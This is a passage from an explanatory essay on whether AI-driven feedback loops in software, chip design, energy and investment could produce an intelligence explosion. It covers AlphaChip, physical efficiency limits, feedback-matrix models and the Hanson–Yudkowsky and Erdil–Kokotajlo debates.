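Google's growing use of AlphaChip is fairly good evidence that its chip designers find it useful, since a bad layout would harm the company far more than a flawed research paper. It isn't evidence that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software of 2026. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) now provides public test designs for modern chips and includes the AlphaChip release both with and without earlier training, so both sides of the dispute can argue from the same public evidence.

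Independent tests of similar methods have had somewhat disappointing results. Wang et al. (2025), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested six leading AI methods on 20 circuits and judged the speed, power use and area of the final designs unsatisfactory. A method can score well on wiring and still produce a poor chip, because the chip's quality also depends on other factors.

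Researchers have responded by giving AI more information. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer*, let the AI adjust an existing layout instead of starting from an empty grid, and report significant improvements when checked with commercial software. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning what makes a layout good from human experts' layouts, because wiring length doesn't account for things like power delivery. Researchers were still asking how to match experts in April 2026, which suggests that the problem is harder than the word "superhuman" in Google's announcements implies.

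All these systems work on one stage of design. AlphaEvolve made an even smaller contribution to a Google chip by removing a few unnecessary bits. General-purpose AI systems that write software well may soon do much more of the design work, because engineers describe circuits in code. But none of these examples comes close to AI running the whole chip technology loop.

### How much better could chips get?

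A chip uses energy when its transistors switch and when it sends signals along its wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy that each could take with the present type of chip. Smaller transistors use less energy, but the energy needed to charge a given length of wire has hardly changed in 10 or 20 years, so wires account for a growing share of the energy a chip uses.

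Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. A 200-fold gain is between seven and eight doublings. Energy efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take around 20 years. In the series of shrinking doubling times with a three-month wait, it would take about six years.

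Going further would need a different type of chip. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information. The calculation goes like this:

1. At ordinary temperatures, one joule of energy is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.
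2. A simple calculation with 8-bit numbers might erase about 10 bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule.
3. Present chips manage about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of about 3 million.

Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might get around even that limit. But current manufacturing technology can provide only about the first 200-fold of the improvement. The rest depends on inventions like those Solomonoff could only hope for.

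Energy sets a different limit on chip production. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. Their share might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips roughly five orders of magnitude more energy (300,000 times as much). Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another nine. Money, materials and construction time would matter long before these limits did.

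### Could a cleverer AI avoid the wait?

Loosemore and Goertzel expect a clever enough AI to find ways around slow physical work, such as designing tiny experiments that give the same information sooner. They think it would be a strange coincidence if science had run short of researchers just as experiments reached their maximum speed. With twice as many scientists, some would surely discover faster ways to experiment.

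This argument is quite persuasive for the research part of the chip technology loop. An AI could test a new material on a tiny sample, find more faults by simulation before tape-out, and perhaps avoid a second batch of test chips. Trillium took 26 months, but a chip spends only three to five months in the factory, so there may be a lot of time to save.

This argument is less persuasive for production. Once a design is finished, the factory is making chips rather than running experiments, and information about chips can't replace the chips themselves. Better planning would help, because silicon spends some of its time in the factory waiting for machines. Manufacturers can already rush an urgent batch, but they would need more machines to rush every batch.

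If AI eliminated every delay except six months for manufacture, packaging and installation, and each generation doubled chip performance, a thousandfold gain would take about five years. Loosemore and Goertzel would call that an explosion, since they would accept even a rise to 1,000 times the human level that took a century. But it wouldn't fit years of hardware progress into months, and it would exceed the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues expect from present technology.

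They also claim that scarce hardware would only "dampen the initial stages" of an explosion. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, they say, the world could perhaps make hundreds of them with a massive effort, but not a million within a couple of years. Hardware would then get cheaper, more AIs would work on making it cheaper still, and the explosion would eventually happen.

The early stage could be long. If the world could run 100 such AIs at first and its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, it would take almost eight years before it could run a million. If better software also cut the computing power each AI needs by two-thirds every year, it would take about four. AI-designed chips might shorten this stage further, but new factories would hardly help during the first four years, because most would still be under construction.

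The starting point now looks much better than Loosemore and Goertzel feared. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could already run millions of automated researchers, so a large workforce would not take years to build up. But that workforce might lack chips for its experiments, and it would have to wait for the same factories to make them.

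## Could software, hardware and investment together do what software alone cannot?

An AI company that runs short of chips can buy more if its AI earns enough to pay for them. More capable AI brings in more money, the money buys more compute, and the extra compute trains and runs still more capable AI. This investment loop doesn't require better hardware, since the company can buy more of the same chips.

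The investment loop needs AI that people will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI that was very good at shortening training runs and poor at everything else could drive a software explosion, but it would generate little revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose a company with 10% more compute can earn 6% more, and it spends all the extra income on chips. Its compute eventually rises by another 6%, then by 3.6%, then by about 2%. The gains shrink toward zero, so this loop can't sustain growth by itself.

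Investors often pay for chips before the AI has earned the money. Compute can therefore grow faster than earnings as long as investors expect those earnings later. If they lost confidence, they could stop buying chips even though the AI was still improving.

### How long can the buying continue?

The number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and growth at that pace soon runs into limits. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026, and from Forethought's estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. It then multiplies both by 3.3 each year, as if the price and power use of each chip stayed the same:

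| Year | One company's yearly spending on compute | AI chips' electricity use at the start of the year, as a share of world supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | 0.3–1% |
| 2027 | $165 billion | 1–3% |
| 2028 | $545 billion | 4–11% |
| 2029 | $1.8 trillion | 12–36% |
| 2030 | $5.9 trillion | 39–117% |

Growth would almost certainly slow before reaching these figures, so they aren't forecasts. Electricity looks like the tightest limit, because nobody could add a third of the world's supply by 2029. Money is nearly as tight a limit. The spending in the last row is about 5% of the world's current annual output, which one company could afford only if AI had made the world much richer.

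So the investment loop could work for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's money and electricity. After that, it would need the economy to grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues also say that electricity, capital and economic growth might limit compute, and add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

### Weak loops can add up

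A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself may still do so with help from another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once. Progress in one kind can make the others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips and better chips run more automated researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates another loop. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

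A feedback matrix is a table for adding up the loops, with a row and a column for each technology. Each entry shows how many times the row's technology eventually doubles when the column's technology doubles once, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With software alone, and a workforce that grows in proportion to software quality, the table would have a single entry, r.

Here is an invented example, in which "hardware" includes both the quality of chips and the number of them:

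| | Effect of doubling software | Effect of doubling hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Further doublings of software | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Further doublings of hardware | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If hardware is fixed, only the 0.8 matters and software progress slows, and if software is fixed, only the 0.7 matters and hardware progress slows. The other two entries connect the loops. The 0.4 covers everything that better software does for hardware, including designing chips and earning the money to buy them.

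Now suppose that software improves by 1%, and follow the effects from one round to the next. In the first round, the gain leads to a further 0.8% gain in software and a 0.4% gain in hardware. In the second, software gains 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.76%, and hardware gains 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.60%:

| Round | Software gain | Hardware gain | Software gain if hardware is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
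| 1 | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 0.60% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 0.72% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.85% | 0.82% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.92% | 0.91% | 0.33% |
| 6 | 1.01% | 1.01% | 0.26% |

By the sixth round, the gains in software and hardware are almost equal, and from then on each round's gains are about 1.1 times the previous round's. This number is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which gains multiply each round once the ratio between them has settled. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. It is 1.1 here because equal gains in both technologies produce 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as much software progress and 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 times as much hardware progress in the next round.

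The result depends heavily on the links between the two technologies. If a power shortage cut the 0.4 to 0.2, the dominant eigenvalue would be exactly 1 and growth would no longer accelerate. Such a cut is a real possibility because the loop depends on power stations and factories.

Progress can also take years to speed up much if the eigenvalue is only slightly above 1. Suppose software and hardware both double in about a year at first, and β is 1 for both, so the growth rate would halve with each doubling if research effort stayed constant. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, each doubling makes progress only 7% faster. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 33 doublings, which take about 13 years. By then, both technologies have improved ten-billion-fold, which is close to Forethought's rough estimates of their limits. With an eigenvalue of 1.5, the same speedup takes fewer than seven doublings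 and less than three years. Neither time includes the wait for new factories.

### A singularity within six years?

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and that automation in other sectors is only 5%. The model reaches a singularity, where growth goes to infinity, within six years.

This result is striking because it requires so little automation outside software. It is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that today's feedback loops are probably too weak to sustain acceleration, because the simulation assumes that AI has already fully automated software research and counts its six years from that point.

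The six years also come from a simple model with uncertain inputs, and a version with realistic construction times might take much longer.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. To see why speed matters, suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work in some field of research and they can't work any faster. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. If the work left to people halves every year, this limit doubles every year.

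Even that might not make progress accelerate, because research effort that doubles every year normally produces only steady exponential progress. For progress to keep speeding up, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI doesn't complete on its own has been falling fast enough to halve in a year, but most of that work is done on computers. AI doesn't seem to be taking over work at a comparable rate in chip factories or on building sites.

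### Can one company take off alone?

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no small group could race ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. Hanson's 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* lists a "local singularity" among several visions of the future in which some part of the world needs unusually little from the rest. Hanson replies that the worldwide division of labour made people rich, and that they are unlikely to give it up soon.

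Hanson developed the argument in a debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep its best improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan could work.

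The closest real example Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse for the first time, along with video conferencing and an early form of the web's linked pages. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it much better at building tools. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

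Yudkowsky replies that human brains did take over the world, so a runaway advantage is possible. He thinks the most important factors are how quickly the output of an improvement process becomes its input and how much each success helps with the next. Hanson doesn't see why AI systems would build up more of an advantage in this way than human teams with good tools.

There is a fairly good reason to think they might. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but people still did nearly all the thinking. Even a perfect word processor can't speed up research much if writing takes a small part of the day. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could be different because it can replace people in a growing share of research, so each improvement speeds up more of the work. Millions of automated researchers might also supply many of the small insights that Hanson says a small team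 would lack.

Hanson was right about how much AI companies would depend on others. They need investors, customers, power companies and a supply chain that no single firm controls. But a company can depend on the world economy without needing it to grow. If it runs a software explosion on chips it already owns, it mostly needs its suppliers to keep the power on. It would need factories to expand if it wanted more chips every month.

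### "Can the economy explode?"

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, agrees with Hanson and goes further. He argues that people have always used their best tools to build better ones, so machines that help to design machines are nothing new. He doubts that a shortage of human programmers is the main constraint on AI progress. Even if it were, a million times as many programmers would soon be limited by a lack of hardware and energy. Removing those bottlenecks would require advancing the whole economy, so an intelligence explosion would depend on whether the economy could grow explosively.

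Vinding quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who in 2010 gave Intel as an example of a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's people and computers together could do what no individual could, and its faster chips helped design the next ones. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger, which happens at most large technology companies.

Naam still doubts that an explosion is near. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The calculation draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calibration puts the gain from better AI at more than half of what is needed. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on the model's input data, and Naam says better data are needed.

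Vinding accepts that the growth rate of the world economy has jumped before, but thinks recent trends in economic growth and hardware give some reason to doubt it will happen again. But those trends come from a world in which most of the work is done by people, who can't be manufactured as machines can. In a review of economic research, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

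If that's right, the answer to Vinding's question is that the economy could probably grow explosively if robots could do nearly all physical work, but better software won't make that happen while people still have to build the factories.

### Erdil's doubts about software alone

Ege Erdil, a co-author of the earlier study of chip efficiency, has become one of the best-known sceptics of a software explosion. He and Tamay Besiroglu said on a podcast that they expected transformative AI no sooner than 2045, according to Metacast's summary, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They stressed that AI progress depends on more hardware, complementary innovations and the wider economy.

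The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, questioned Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about their forecasts. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, earlier than before. Erdil thinks their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes something like ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data much more efficiently. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

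Kokotajlo thinks that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027 and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil is less sceptical than his 10–20% estimate suggests, because it allows for the chance that nobody automates AI research within three years. If that chance were 50%, the estimate would imply a 20–40% chance of an enormous software explosion once research was automated. Davidson and Houlden, usually optimists in this debate, gave a roughly 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year after full automation. Patel also found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than expected, including that either forecast is alarming enough to need a serious plan.

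The wider economy might also matter less than Erdil and Besiroglu suggested in 2025, because AI research produces methods that work in many fields. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives the example of the Transformer, which researchers invented for translation but which also turned out to be good at generating text and images. So an AI good only at AI research could still produce a successor good at most things, and that successor could earn money in the rest of the economy.

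Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other subjects. This is some evidence against the idea that AI companies need a steady flow of new insights from everyone else. It doesn't show whether the companies could keep improving the data enough for ten more years' worth of progress without new information from the world.

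### Would a slower explosion still count?

Hanson accepts that growth could become explosive. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the world economy to go through a roughly decade-long transition some time in the next few centuries. Afterwards it might double every few months, compared with every 15 years now. Doubling every three months would be 60 times as fast. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mainly about whether one small group could leave everyone else behind.

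*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise separates the software loop, which might take months, from broader loops that might take 5 to 20 years. It argues that the broader loops could still make society change 10 or even 100 times as fast without superintelligence.

Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition, and the strict definition is easier to meet here. Growth that reaches infinity meets it whether that takes two years or 20. The looser definition requires years of AI progress to happen in months, however long the build-up takes.

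A broad acceleration could also meet the looser definition, but only late on. In the simplest model of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, progress is twice as fast as at the start when half that time has passed, and ten times as fast when nine-tenths has passed. If Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation followed that pattern, progress would be twice as fast after three years and ten times as fast after about five years and five months. With a 20-year build-up, progress would be ten times as fast after 18 years, provided that chips, power and software could all keep improving for that long.
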